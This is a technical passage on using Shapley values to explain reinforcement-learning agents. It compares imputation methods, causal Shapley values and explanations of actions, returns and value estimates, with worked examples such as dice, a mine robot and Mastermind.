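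Even in the dice game, the match between attributions and actions depends on how the episodes begin. Suppose half of them start at (6,4) and the other half with a random roll, as before. The state values and best actions stay the same, but the agent now spends much more time at (6,4), where the value is 1. This raises the baseline from 0.66 to 0.83, and the average estimate given a 4 on the second die from 0.59 to 0.95. In state (5,4), the policy still keeps the 5. If the 5 becomes known first, it changes the prediction by 0.78 − 0.83 = −0.05, and if it becomes known second, by 0.50 − 0.95 = −0.45. Its attribution therefore falls from about +0.01 to −0.25. The agent chooses an action by comparing actions within one state, while the attribution depends on how that state compares with the others the agent usually visits, so there is no general reason for the two to agree.

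### Why the average attribution is zero

In the prediction game, each feature's attribution always averages to zero over all the states the agent visits, so this average can't show which features matter overall.

To see why, take any set $C$ of features and average $\hat v_s(C)$ over the steady-state distribution. Knowing $C$ sorts the states into groups that look alike, and $\hat v_s(C)$ is the average estimate within the group. Averaging the group averages, each weighted by how often the agent is in that group, gives back the overall average:

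$$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim p^\pi}\big[\hat v_s(C)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{E}[\hat v(S) \mid S_C]\big] = \mathbb{E}[\hat v(S)]$$

The same holds for $C \cup \{i\}$, so each marginal contribution $\hat v_s(C \cup \{i\}) - \hat v_s(C)$ averages to zero. The Shapley value is a weighted sum of these marginal contributions, and the weights don't depend on the state, so it also averages to zero.

Beechey and colleagues introduce this result as a consequence of efficiency, but efficiency alone implies only that the summed contributions of all features average to zero. One feature could still average +1 and another −1. Their proof uses the stronger argument above. That argument requires the average over states to use the same distribution as the characteristic function, and it doesn't hold in general for marginal imputation. Their 2023 paper described the mean attribution over the data as a global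 measure for supervised models, but with this kind of characteristic function, that measure can't distinguish an important feature from an irrelevant one.

The obvious fix is to average absolute values. In the dice game, each die's mean absolute attribution is about 0.17, and in the four-square grid it is 0.5 for $y$ and 0 for $x$. These averages rank features by their typical influence on the estimate, but they don't show whether a feature raises or lowers it, and they no longer divide up any quantity. In state (3,6), for instance, the absolute contributions add up to 0.45, while the gap that the original contributions divide is 0.01.

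Beechey and colleagues suggest averaging over a different set of states, such as especially important ones or those in which a feature has a particular value. The second die contributes +0.23 on average over all visits in which it shows a 6, and about −0.20 over all visits in which it shows a 3. An engineer could learn more from a list of such averages than from one number per feature.

These averages are easy to misread because the baseline still comes from the steady-state distribution. By efficiency, the average contributions add up to the difference between the mean estimate in the chosen states and the usual mean. For the opening rolls of the dice game, this difference is 0.55 − 0.66 = −0.11, so each die averages about −0.06. The averages are negative only because opening rolls are worse than the dice the agent usually has. The same dice are no worse for the agent at the start of an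 episode than later on.

One could also divide up the critic's predictability instead of its estimate. Beechey and colleagues describe a method for supervised models, by Covert and colleagues (2020), in which the characteristic function is the expected error when only some features are known. In the road-sign example, one could use the squared error in guessing the critic's output. This error is 0.25 with neither feature known and 0 with either or both, so each feature accounts for a reduction of 0.125. This measure is not zero, unlike the signed average, and it divides up a definite total, unlike the mean absolute value.

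### What uniqueness leaves open

Shapley proved that his formula is the only one that satisfies all four axioms. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) gives a short proof that writes every game as a weighted sum of unanimity games. A unanimity game has value 1 if every member of a particular group takes part, and 0 otherwise. Players outside the group never change the result, so nullity gives them zero. Members are interchangeable, so symmetry and efficiency give each an equal share of the 1. Linearity then determines each player's contribution in any game.

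In state (3,6) of the dice game, the first die alone is worth −0.21 relative to the baseline, and the second alone is worth +0.24. These add up to +0.03, but the state's value is only 0.01 above the baseline, so the remaining −0.02 is a joint effect that appears only when both dice are known. Each die gets its own effect plus half of the joint effect, so the first gets −0.21 − 0.01 = −0.22 and the second gets +0.24 − 0.01 = +0.23. In state (1,1), each die alone is worth −0.21 and the joint effect is +0.12, so each die gets −0.21 + 0.06 = −0.15.

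The proof is a reason to use Shapley values only if one accepts the axioms. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) questions linearity, which it calls additivity. This axiom suits models that add up separate effects, but the paper argues that the axiom is much less helpful for other models if the user wants to know which change in the input would move the prediction most.

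Its example is a product of independent features that each average zero. Suppose a value estimate is $x_1 x_2$, with $x_1 = 0.1$ and $x_2 = 5$. The estimate is 0.5, but knowing only one feature leaves the prediction at 0. Whichever feature becomes known second gets the whole 0.5, so averaging over the two orders gives each feature a Shapley value of 0.25. Yet raising $x_1$ by 0.1 would double the estimate, while raising $x_2$ by 0.1 would add only 0.01. Shapley values don't show which feature to change, because they measure how much each feature contributed to the estimate rather than how much the estimate would respond to a change in that feature.

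Other axioms lead to other divisions. Banzhaf values, which Beechey and colleagues mention as an alternative, give every subset of the other players equal weight. In the parliament, each party makes the difference in two of the four subsets of the others, so each gets ½. The total is 1.5, although there is only one vote to pass. An engineer would usually want the contributions to a value estimate to add up to the gap, which is a good reason to prefer Shapley values.

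The four axioms determine a unique division of credit only once the characteristic function $v(C)$ is defined for every subset of features. A trained critic defines it only for the full set, so anyone using Shapley values must choose how to define it for the other subsets. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) lists several ways researchers have done this. Some retrain the model on every subset of features. Others keep one model and average its output, either over inputs that match the known feature values or as if the features were independent. All of these methods use Shapley's formula and satisfy the axioms for their own choice of $v$, but they can give different attributions for the same prediction.

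Retraining is an awkward way to explain a value estimate, because each new critic has its own errors and the engineer wants to explain the original one. Both kinds of averaging are in use. *SHAP-Guided Kernel Actor-Critic for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) attributes a critic's output to state features and includes a version of its method for each kind of averaging, with the same Shapley formula in both.

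## What should stand in for a feature that is treated as unknown?

A value network needs a complete input. To find what it would estimate without the battery charge, an engineer has to replace the charge with another number. Blur maps and Shapley values both involve such a substitution, and the choice of substitute can completely change the result.

For example, a robot works in a mine and observes two features: $x_1$ is 1 inside the tunnel and 0 outside, and $x_2$ is 1 when its lamp is on and 0 when it is off. The robot's policy is to switch the lamp on whenever it enters the tunnel and off whenever it leaves, so the two features are always equal. The robot spends half its time in the tunnel. Its value network outputs $10x_1$, which does not depend on $x_2$, so the estimate is 10 inside the tunnel, 0 outside and 5 on average.

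### Placeholders

The simplest substitute is a fixed placeholder, such as 0 for every unknown feature. When the robot is in the tunnel, this gives the tunnel feature a Shapley value of 10 and the lamp feature a value of 0. But if the placeholder is 1, both contributions are 0, because both features are already 1 and hiding them changes nothing.

A number that never occurs in the data, such as −1, is no better. The network multiplies −1 by 10, and the tunnel feature's contribution becomes 20. Beechey and colleagues point out that nothing leads an agent to treat a placeholder as a sign of missing information unless it was trained with that placeholder.

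A blur adapts to the image and works reasonably well for hiding one small patch. But Shapley values also require estimates with most of the screen hidden, and screens that are sharp in a few places and blurred everywhere else never appear in the game.

### Values from the agent's experience

Instead of a single placeholder, one can average over values from states that the agent has visited. Conditional imputation, which the prediction game uses, averages over the states that match the known features. Marginal imputation takes the unknown features from any visited state, whether or not it matches:

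$$\hat v_s^{\,\text{marg}}(C) = \sum_{s'} p^\pi(s')\,\hat v(s_C, s'_{\bar C})$$

Here $(s_C, s'_{\bar C})$ is a combined state, with the known features from $s$ and all the others from $s'$. For the robot in the tunnel with its lamp on, the two methods give:

| Known features | Conditional | Marginal |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5 | 5 |
| Tunnel only | 10 | 10 |
| Lamp only | 10 | 5 |
| Both | 10 | 10 |

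Conditional and marginal imputation differ only when the lamp alone is known. With conditional imputation, a lit lamp implies that the robot is in the tunnel, so the estimate is 10. Marginal imputation combines the lit lamp with a random location, which is outside the tunnel half the time, so the average is 5.

Conditional imputation gives the location and the lamp contributions of 2.5 each, while marginal imputation gives the location 5 and the lamp 0. Both results are reasonable. The first reflects that an observer can learn as much about the estimate from the lamp as from the location, and the second that the network computes the estimate from the location alone.

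### Outputs in states the agent never visits

Marginal imputation uses the network's outputs at $(1,0)$, in the tunnel with the lamp off, and at $(0,1)$, outside with the lamp on. The robot never visits either state, so training never corrects those outputs directly.

Suppose that the network instead outputs −40 at $(1,0)$ and 0 at $(0,1)$, while its outputs in the two visited states stay the same. With only the tunnel feature known, marginal imputation now gives ½ × (−40) + ½ × 10 = −15. The contributions at $(1,1)$ become

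$$\phi_{\text{tunnel}} = \tfrac12\,[(-15 - 5) + (10 - 5)] = -7.5$$

$$\phi_{\text{lamp}} = \tfrac12\,[(5 - 5) + (10 - (-15))] = 12.5$$

According to this attribution, being in the tunnel lowers the estimate, even though the estimate is always 10 inside and 0 outside. The explanation is now largely determined by a single output that training may never have adjusted. Conditional imputation still gives 2.5 and 2.5, because it never uses that output.

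More generally, if the output at $(1,0)$ is $c$, the contributions are $(10 + c)/4$ for the tunnel and $(10 - c)/4$ for the lamp. Someone who could set $c$ could therefore divide the 5 points in any way. For example, if $c = -10$, the tunnel gets 0 and the lamp gets 5.

In *Training Characteristic Functions with Reinforcement Learning*, Wäldchen, Huber and Pokutta (2022) describe a general weakness of methods that evaluate unrealistic inputs. Someone can replace a model with one that gives the same outputs on realistic data but arbitrary outputs elsewhere. The paper cites several demonstrations in which researchers did this to hide a classifier's biases from gradient maps, integrated gradients and Shapley-based methods. A value network can have the same problem without deliberate manipulation, because ordinary training can leave its outputs arbitrary in states the agent never visited.

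Unrealistic inputs can also contain new patterns. Wäldchen and colleagues show an example in which an optimiser searched for the fewest pixels that would keep an image classifier predicting "bird" when random values replaced the rest. The chosen pixels formed the outline of a bird's head that wasn't in the photograph. The random pixels were independent of the chosen ones, so the outline stood out and the classifier responded to it.

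### The dispute over unused features and impossible inputs

In 2020, Janzing and colleagues, and separately Sundararajan and Najmi, objected to conditional imputation. According to Beechey and colleagues, both groups argued that a feature the model doesn't use should always get zero, which marginal imputation guarantees and conditional imputation does not. Conditional imputation gives the robot's lamp 2.5 even though an engineer could disconnect the lamp from the network without changing any estimate. Someone using this method to check whether a critic uses a faulty sensor would get the wrong answer.

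Frye and colleagues (2020) object to marginal imputation because it evaluates combinations of features that cannot occur together. Beechey and colleagues agree, and argue that a change in output has no clear meaning if one of the inputs isn't a valid state. In response to the point about unused features, they say neural networks tend to use every available feature to some degree, so an unused feature is rare outside contrived examples.

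That reply is incomplete because the objection applies just as much to features that the network barely uses. If the network computed $10x_1 + 0.01x_2$, it would technically use the lamp, but conditional imputation would still attribute about 2.5 to the lamp, compared with 0.005 under marginal imputation.

A better defence of conditional imputation is that it gives the same explanation for networks that make identical estimates in every state the robot visits. Networks that compute $10x_1$, $10x_2$ and $5x_1 + 5x_2$ do this, so we can't tell from the robot's experience whether one is more accurate than another. Conditional imputation attributes 2.5 to each feature in all three. Marginal imputation gives 5 and 0 for $10x_1$, 0 and 5 for $10x_2$, and 2.5 and 2.5 for $5x_1 + 5x_2$. These differences are irrelevant if we want to know what we can learn from the estimate about the robot's situation.

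They become relevant if the lamp fails in the tunnel, because the robot is then at $(1,0)$, where the altered network outputs −40. The conditional attribution did not show this. Defenders of marginal imputation can fairly say that such an output is a property of the network that an engineer may need to know about.

This reply works only if the combined state could occur. In Pendulum, a standard control task in which the agent swings a pole upright, the features are the cosine of the pole's angle, the sine of that angle, and the pole's angular velocity. Marginal imputation can combine a cosine of 1 with a sine of 1, which is impossible for any angle. The robot's state $(1,0)$, by contrast, could occur even without a sensor failure, because a different policy could leave the lamp off. In reinforcement learning, features may be correlated because of physics or because of the agent's policy,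 and conditional imputation treats both cases alike.

Conditional imputation suits an engineer who wants to know what information the estimate reflects, while marginal imputation suits one who wants to know which inputs the network uses. With marginal imputation, it also helps to check the individual outputs before averaging them. If the robot's return is always between 0 and 10, an output of −40 is a clear sign that the attribution relies on a state the network cannot evaluate correctly.

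### Training with hidden features

Another option is to train the agent with features missing, so that no substitute is needed afterwards. However, training a separate agent for each subset of features would explain the new agents rather than the original one. Beechey and colleagues add that learning may fail to converge when important features are missing.

Wäldchen and colleagues trained a single network to handle many subsets. Their agents learned Connect Four, a game in which two players drop coloured pieces into a grid and try to line up four of their own. The input has one layer for each player's pieces and a third that shows which squares are free. To hide a piece's colour, the researchers set its entry to 0 in both players' layers. The third layer still showed that the square was occupied, so the agent could choose legal moves.

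They trained three agents with PPO and hid the colours of a random selection of pieces on every turn. The agents differed in the largest share of colours that could be hidden:

| Colours hidden in training | Wins against a tree-search program | Optimal moves predicted, out of 41 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.6% | 39 |
| Up to half | 66.0% | 39 |
| Up to all | 46.9% | 29 |

The win rates are for games with all colours visible, against a program limited to 1,000 simulations. Hiding colours in training therefore made the agents weaker players. The attributions explain these weaker agents, so the method doesn't help someone who already has a trained agent and wants to explain it.

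After training, the characteristic function is the network's output when it is given only the colours in $C$. Wäldchen and colleagues define one for the value output and another for the probability of the preferred move. They tested only the one for move probability, because the agent does not use the value output to choose moves after training.

The test used 500 positions in which the agent was at least 90% sure of a winning move. The three pieces that the move would join into a line of four should have the highest attributions. On at least 75% of the boards, at least two of these pieces were among the three ranked highest. The results were best when the calculation kept at least half the colours visible, and worse when it could hide all of them.

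The agent trained with up to all colours hidden had the same problem. When more than half the colours were missing, its move probabilities were essentially random on many boards. Wäldchen and colleagues suggest that there may be no clear best move to learn from so little information, and that the part of the training objective that favours even probabilities was too weak to produce a neutral output.

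Beechey and colleagues criticise the method for limiting how many features can be hidden, since a feature's importance may emerge only when enough others are hidden. This is a fair criticism of the version that keeps half the colours visible. That version also loses efficiency, meaning that its contributions no longer add up to the gap from the baseline. The criticism doesn't apply to the agent trained with up to all colours hidden, though that agent's outputs were unreliable.

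Avoiding unrealistic inputs was also not enough to produce the best attributions. A plain gradient map and several other standard methods found the three winning pieces much more often than Shapley values did.

A value output might handle missing information better than a policy. Even with every colour hidden, the average result of such games is still a well-defined best prediction. Wäldchen and colleagues suggest Q-learning for this reason but did not test it.

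Even a well-trained value output would measure something slightly different from the prediction game, because hiding colours during training affects the agent's moves as well as its estimates. The value of a half-hidden board is therefore a prediction for a player who must also choose the next move without those colours. That value may be low partly because such a player is more likely to make a mistake. Conditional imputation instead averages estimates made for the original policy.

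### Which policy's states?

Marginal and conditional imputation both average over states the agent has visited. In supervised learning, the data for this average usually come from a fixed dataset, but a reinforcement learning agent produces its own data, which change whenever its policy changes.

For large tasks, Beechey and colleagues suggest learning the conditional steady-state distribution from a replay buffer, a store of past experience used to train many agents. This is convenient, but a buffer filled during training also contains states visited under earlier policies.

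The difference can reverse the sign of an attribution. Take the delivery robot with the linear estimate $4 + 6x_1 - 2x_2$, when charge $x_1$ and distance $x_2$ are both 0.5 and the estimate is 6. An earlier policy let the battery run low, with an average charge of 0.3. The current policy recharges often, and the average is 0.8. Suppose that distance varies in the same way under both policies, averages 0.5 and is independent of charge. Marginal and conditional imputation then agree, and charge contributes 6 × (0.5 − average charge):

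| Reference states | Average charge | Baseline | Contribution of charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier policy | 0.3 | 4.8 | +1.2 |
| Replay buffer, half from each policy | 0.55 | 6.3 | −0.3 |
| Current policy | 0.8 | 7.8 | −1.8 |

The network and the robot's state are the same in every row. A half-full battery is better than usual under the earlier policy but worse than usual under the current one. Using the replay buffer gives a third result, which compares the robot with a mix of states that neither policy produces on its own.

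An engineer who tracked this attribution during training might wrongly conclude that the critic had changed how it evaluates charge. Keeping the reference states fixed, as Beylier and colleagues did with the frames for their saliency maps, prevents this mistake. But the agent may gradually stop visiting some of those states, and the critic's estimates for them may become less accurate.

*SHAP-Guided Kernel Actor-Critic for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* reports how attributions changed while agents learned the Pendulum task. With marginal imputation, the cosine of the angle ranked first throughout, but the sine overtook angular velocity for second place by the end. The paper plausibly explains this change by noting that the agent first needs momentum to swing the pole up and later needs to hold it at the right angle. But a trained agent also spends more time near the upright position,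 so the reference states changed along with the critic, which may have contributed to the new ranking.

With conditional imputation, the sine was prominent early in training, and the attributions later became more even across the three features. In BipedalWalker, where a two-legged robot learns to walk, marginal attributions were mostly close to zero except for a few speeds. Conditional attributions were larger, and joint angles, body posture and foot contact also received them.

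These comparisons don't isolate the effect of imputation, because the algorithm uses the attributions in training, so each version produced its own agent and critic. The agents' average returns were similar (−139.8 and −141.9 in Pendulum, 279.2 and 275.7 in BipedalWalker), so they give no reason to prefer either kind of imputation. A cleaner test would apply both kinds to the same critic with the same reference states.

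### Causal Shapley values

Conditional imputation uses correlations without considering what causes them. The mine robot's lamp is on because the robot is in the tunnel, and switching the lamp on wouldn't move the robot. In 2020, Heskes and colleagues proposed causal Shapley values, which take this into account. For a value estimate, the characteristic function would be

$$\hat v_s^{\,\text{causal}}(C) = \mathbb{E}\big[\hat v(S) \mid do(S_C = s_C)\big]$$

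The $do$ means that we set the known features to their values from outside instead of just observing them. This changes the features they influence but leaves the causes of the known features unchanged.

The result depends on what one assumes about the causes. The table gives the contributions of the tunnel and the lamp, in that order, for the original network and for the one that outputs −40 at $(1,0)$:

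| Causal assumption | Original network | Altered network |
|---|---|---|
| Location determines the lamp | 5, 0 | 5, 0 |
| The lamp determines location | 2.5, 2.5 | −10, 15 |
| Something else determines both | 5, 0 | −7.5, 12.5 |

The correct assumption for this robot is that location determines the lamp. Setting the location to "in the tunnel" then also turns the lamp on, so the calculation never uses the output at $(1,0)$. But it still uses the output at $(0,1)$, so causal Shapley values don't avoid unvisited states altogether. Since the link between location and lamp exists only because of the robot's policy, a new policy may require a new causal assumption.

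*Causal versus Marginal Shapley Values for Robotic Lever Manipulation* (Remman, Strümke and Lekkas, 2021) applies the method to a robot arm that moves a lever to a target angle. The paper explains the actor's outputs, which are the movements of three joints and the gripper, so its results concern the policy and not a value estimate. The agent observes eight features: three joint angles, the gripper opening, the horizontal and vertical distances from the gripper to the lever, and the lever's current and target angles.

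They assumed that the joint angles influence the gripper features and distances, and that all of these influence the lever's current angle. They then compared causal Shapley values with marginal ones at three moments, as the arm pushed, grasped and pulled the lever. The marginal version generally gave more credit to the distances. While the arm was pulling, the distances received over half the total magnitude of the marginal Shapley values for three of the four outputs. The causal version generally gave more credit to the joint angles, which help determine those distances.

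Remman and colleagues consider the causal result closer to human intuition, since the actor controls the joints and needs to know their positions. But the assumed order moves credit towards features near its top, so the result can't confirm that the order is right. Their software also forced them to include some causal links they didn't believe in. For instance, the target angle influences no other feature but still needed a place in the order. They put it first, and its attribution stayed about the same as in the marginal version, which suggests that the false links had little effect.

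At the moment of grasping, the lever's current angle had the highest attribution in the marginal version and the lowest overall in the causal version, although grasping the lever requires information about its position. Remman and colleagues call this curious and suggest that the causal method assigned some of the angle's attribution to the features above it in the order.

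## How does explaining a prediction differ from explaining an action or the return obtained?

A feature's large attribution in a value estimate does not imply that the agent acts on that feature or needs it to do well. Beechey and colleagues therefore distinguish between explaining an agent's behaviour (the probability of an action), its outcome (the expected return) and a prediction (an estimate of that return). All three explanations apply Shapley's formula to the same state features. They differ only in the characteristic function, which defines what happens when some features are unknown.

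### Three characteristic functions

A behaviour explanation needs the probability that the agent would take action $a$ in state $s$ if it knew only the features in $C$. Beechey and colleagues use the average probability of that action over the states that match the known features:

$$\tilde\pi_s^a(C) = \sum_{s'} p^\pi(s' \mid s_C)\,\pi(s',a)$$

This is conditional imputation applied to the policy instead of the critic. It is also the closest approximation to the original policy, in expected squared error, that uses only the features in $C$.

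An outcome explanation needs the return that the agent would get by acting on this partial information:

$$\tilde v_s(C) = \mathbb{E}_{\mu}[G_t \mid S_t = s]$$

Here $\mu$ is a modified policy that uses the probabilities $\tilde\pi_s^a(C)$ in state $s$ and the original policy $\pi$ in every other state.

A prediction explanation uses the average estimate $\hat v_s(C)$ from the prediction game. The agent still sees everything and acts as usual, and only the person or network making the forecast lacks information.

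If the estimate is accurate, the outcome and prediction functions both equal the state's true value once all features are known. Each explanation divides the gap between a baseline and that value among the features. The baseline for a prediction is the average estimate over the states the agent visits, whereas for an outcome it is the return from this same state if the agent acts there without any information.

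### The road signs under all three explanations

At the near junction, a car that knows neither the arrow nor the distance could be at either junction. Its usual policy turns right at one and left at the other, so it turns left with probability 0.5. A left turn brings a return of 9 and a right turn −1, so its expected return is 4. Either feature is enough to identify the junction and restore the left turn. The same reasoning gives the other rows:

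| Junction | Quantity explained | Neither feature known | One or both known | Contribution of each feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far | Probability of turning right | 0.5 | 1 | +0.25 |
| Far | Outcome | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Far | Prediction | 8.5 | 8 | −0.25 |
| Near | Probability of turning left | 0.5 | 1 | +0.25 |
| Near | Outcome | 4 | 9 | +2.5 |
| Near | Prediction | 8.5 | 9 | +0.25 |

At the far junction, the sign determines which way the car turns, but both roads are equally long, so the sign has no effect on the return. It lowers the prediction because it reveals that the car has a long way to go. At the near junction, all three contributions are positive, but the outcome contribution is ten times the prediction contribution. The sign prevents a turn that would reduce the return by 10, while an observer who reads the sign raises the prediction by only 0.5.

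Each feature's prediction contributions necessarily average to zero over the two junctions. Its outcome contributions average 1.25 because the outcome baseline differs between states. Beechey and colleagues leave open whether the outcome average is useful.

These results depend on how we define acting with partial information. Beechey and colleagues also consider a car that ignores the distance, following the arrow if it is visible and turning at random otherwise. The arrow then gets +0.5 for the chosen turn and the full 5 for the outcome at the near junction, and the distance gets nothing. Marginal imputation gives the same result for a policy that reads only the arrow. The choice between conditional and marginal imputation therefore affects explanations of behaviour and outcomes, as well as explanations of predictions.

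### When the explanations disagree completely

In the four-square grid described earlier, each move gives a reward of −1 and reaching the goal at the top brings a further 10. In a lower square, the $y$ coordinate contributes −0.5 to the action value of moving north, because it shows that the goal is two moves away instead of one. But north is the best action in every square, so the agent moves north and gets a return of 8 from a lower square whether or not it knows $y$. All behaviour and outcome attributions are therefore zero.

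The opposite can happen in noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe). Beechey and colleagues consider an agent that plays perfectly against a perfect opponent, with a reward of −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Every game ends in a draw, so an accurate estimate is 0 in every state the agent visits. No feature can change this estimate, so every prediction attribution is zero. In the example position, the opponent has two marks in a line and the agent must block the third square. If the agent couldn't see one of those marks, it might play elsewhere and lose, so the two marked squares have the highest outcome attributions.

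The zero attributions in this game depend on an accurate value estimate. A half-trained critic that outputs −0.3 in some positions and 0 in others would have nonzero attributions, although the agent's actual results might be the same.

The two examples are extreme because the policy is constant in one and the value is constant in the other. Beechey and colleagues (2023) also compared outcome and prediction attributions on a randomly generated 80-state grid and found that they differed in every state.

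Behaviour and outcome explanations can disagree even when both are nonzero. In one state of another small grid from the 2023 paper, the $x$ coordinate contributes more than $y$ to the probability of the best action, but the two contribute equally to the outcome. Knowing $x$ also makes the worst action more likely. An attribution of one action's probability leaves out changes in the other actions' probabilities, so it can't show how much the feature contributes to the outcome.

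### The same clue in Mastermind

In the reduced Mastermind game, the optimal agent opens with AA. Over all the states it visits, it guesses AA half the time, and its average value estimate is −0.625. On the empty board, the probability of AA is 1 and the value estimate is −1. The empty first row shows that the game has just begun, so its features have large positive attributions for behaviour and large negative ones for prediction. Every outcome attribution is zero because all four opening guesses have the same expected return.

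Suppose the code is AB. After the opening guess, the position clue is 1, meaning that one letter is correct and in place. The remaining possibilities are AB and BA, and the agent tries BA. To see what the clue contributes, suppose that everything else on the board is already known and the clue becomes known last:

| Quantity | Without the clue | With the clue |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of guessing BA | 2/3 | 1 |
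| Expected return if the agent acts on what is known | −5/6 | −1/2 |
| Estimated return | −1/3 | −1/2 |

Without the clue, the board is also consistent with a clue of 0, which would mean the code is BB. The agent encounters a clue of 1 twice as often as a clue of 0, so it would guess BA two thirds of the time and BB one third. Guessing BB is certain to be wrong here and reveals nothing new, so it gives an expected return of −1.5 instead of −0.5. The clue therefore raises the expected return by 1/3. It lowers the value estimate by 1/6, because the estimate without the clue also allows for a clue of 0, which would identify the code and bring a return of 0.

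This is one of many possible orders, but the published Shapley values have the same signs. The clue has large positive attributions for behaviour and outcome and a large negative one for prediction. Someone who mistook the prediction explanation for an outcome explanation would conclude that the agent does better without the clue.

In the last state of this episode, the clues for the second guess, BA, show that both letters are correct but misplaced, so the code must be AB. The second guess and its clues have high attributions in all three explanations because they determine the next guess, that guess earns the best possible return, and an observer can predict the return from them.

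### Using one explanation to check another

In both Minesweeper states that Beechey and colleagues show, a single opened square has the highest behaviour and outcome attributions. Many squares help to locate one of the two mines, but only the number on this square determines where the other one is. Opened squares have positive prediction attributions for a different reason, which is that boards with more open squares are usually less risky.

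In the second state, the unopened squares that hide the mines have negative outcome attributions. Beechey and colleagues suggested that seeing a square unopened makes the agent more likely to open it, which here would end the game. They tested this with behaviour attributions and found that each unopened square contributed positively to the probability of opening it. The outcome attributions alone could not have confirmed this, because they show how much a feature changes the return but not which actions cause the change.

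A mistake in the 2023 paper shows that such tests are necessary, because a wrong attribution can still have a plausible explanation. In Taxi, a task where the agent collects a passenger and drives to a destination, the paper reported that the taxi's $y$ coordinate contributed more to the outcome than $x$. It explained that knowing $y$ prevents the agent from attempting a pick-up in the wrong place, which carries a penalty of 10. The 2025 paper corrects this result. The two attributions had been swapped, and $x$ contributes more.

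### From a criticism to a separate question

The 2023 paper already contained the formula for attributing value estimates, but its main purpose was to criticise that practice. According to Beechey and colleagues, such attributions have "no relation to the performance or behaviour of an agent". They argue that a value function always predicts the return of the original policy. Hiding a feature from the agent would change its actions and therefore its return, but the calculation never evaluates the changed policy. Their proposed alternative, SVERL-P, does evaluate it, and became the outcome explanation of the 2025 paper.

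The 2023 paper acknowledges that the attributions explain the value function as a predictor, but treats this mainly as a limitation. The 2025 paper keeps the formula but treats prediction as something to explain in its own right, with its own statement of the four axioms. It also reinterprets several earlier studies that applied SHAP, a software package for computing Shapley values, to value functions. The 2023 paper presents these studies as examples of a mistaken approach, whereas the 2025 paper classifies their results as prediction explanations with marginal imputation and says the mistake is to interpret them as explanations of behaviour.

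The later view is more convincing. In noughts and crosses, zero is the correct answer to the question of which squares help forecast the result, because none do. "No relation" was also too strong, since the estimate is of a particular policy's return, and a different policy would generally lead to different estimates and attributions. A value-based agent even chooses its actions by comparing its estimates of their values. The 2023 argument does establish that a feature's attribution in a value estimate doesn't directly show its effect on actions or returns.

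### What follows from hiding features in one state only?

In the outcome explanation, Beechey and colleagues hide features only in the state under study, so that any change in return comes from what the agent does in that state.

One concerns states to which the agent returns. In a five-state grid from both papers, the agent should move east from state 1, from which its return is 6. Moving north there runs into a wall, costs 1 and leaves the agent where it was. An agent that knows neither coordinate moves east with probability 1/7 and otherwise north, and it is just as uninformed on the next attempt. If $p$ is the probability of moving east, the expected return $v$ satisfies

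$$v = -1 + 7p + (1-p)\,v, \qquad \text{so} \qquad v = 7 - \frac{1}{p}$$

The return is 0 when neither coordinate is known. Knowing $y$ alone raises $p$ to 1/3 and the return to 4. Knowing $x$, with or without $y$, raises $p$ to 1 and the return to 6. The Shapley values are therefore 4 for $x$ and 2 for $y$.

One could instead hide the features for a single time step and let the agent see everything if it is still in state 1 afterwards. The return would then be $5 + p$, and the Shapley values would be about 0.76 for $x$ and 0.10 for $y$. Their ratio changes from 2 to 8, although the agent and the grid are the same. Neither version is wrong, but the published one measures how much return the agent loses by being uninformed on every visit to this state, and that loss is much larger when a mistake leaves the agent stuck.

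In a large environment, an agent may never visit the same state twice, in which case the two versions give the same result. Hiding a feature then affects only one action, after which the agent sees everything again and can often correct any mistake. A robot that takes one step the wrong way down a corridor loses two steps. The outcome attribution of its position sensor may therefore be small in every state, even if the robot could never reach its destination without the sensor.

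Measuring that kind of dependence requires hiding the feature in every state. The 2023 paper defines a version that does this, and *BXRL* (2026), which adapts the method to other measures of behaviour, describes the same distinction. In the road-sign example, if the car turns right at the far junction and also lacks information at the near one, its expected return is −1 + 4 = 3 instead of 8. If features are hidden only at the far junction, the return stays at 8 and the sign gets no credit.

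The modified policy also doesn't adapt to the missing information. When neither feature is known, the car turns left or right with equal probability, because the policy averages what the car normally does. Always turning left when the sign is missing would lose nothing at either junction. The outcome contributions of 2.5 each at the near junction therefore measure how much this policy depends on the sign, but don't show that the task requires it.

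Acting on partial information can also lead the agent into states it normally never visits. On the empty Mastermind board, an uninformed agent may open with BB. The outcome attributions are zero only if the agent plays well after that opening, as the optimal policy does. A learned agent may have had little practice in the positions that follow, and its attributions would then partly reflect its poor play there.

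The main restriction on an outcome explanation is that it covers only how features affect the agent's actions. *BXRL* points out that a feature can be central to how the environment works and still have zero importance if it doesn't affect any decision. Suppose a delivery robot has a nearly empty battery and only one road to follow. Its expected return is low because of the battery, but it would take the same road without knowing the charge, so an outcome explanation gives charge zero importance. A prediction explanation can attribute the low estimate to charge by comparing this state with others the robot visits.

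### Attributing actions without values

Much other work explains only behaviour. *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) attributes an agent's actions to state features and separately trains a simpler model, such as a decision tree, to imitate the agent. In LunarLander, where the agent lands a spacecraft, vertical velocity had the largest influence on the actions of all three trained agents. This result doesn't show whether a given velocity raises or lowers the expected return.

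One of the Ms. Pac-Man agents took the same action throughout, and its attributions were negligible. As in the grid where north is always best, there was no change in behaviour for the features to explain. A critic's value estimates for such an agent could still vary from state to state, and so could the attributions for those estimates.

For policies that output a single action, ReShap's characteristic function averages the actions themselves. With two actions numbered −1 and 1, this average is the probability of one action on a different scale. But Ms. Pac-Man has nine actions, and the average of actions 6 and 8 is 7, which is a different move. Beechey and colleagues had rejected this calculation for discrete actions in 2023. Averaging actions makes sense when they are continuous, such as a motor's torque. ReShap also includes a version that averages probabilities.

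Qian and colleagues describe both papers by Beechey and colleagues as attributing the outputs of value functions. That description fits explanations of predictions but leaves out explanations of actions and of the return obtained, so the distinction is still easy to miss.

### Which explanation answers which question?

*FastSVERL* (Beechey and Şimşek, 2025), a conference poster, summarises the three targets as "Why this action?", "Why this expected return?" and "Why this value estimate?". The second question is ambiguous. An engineer who asks why the expected return is low often wants to know what is bad about the state, as with the robot's battery, and needs a prediction explanation based on an accurate estimate.

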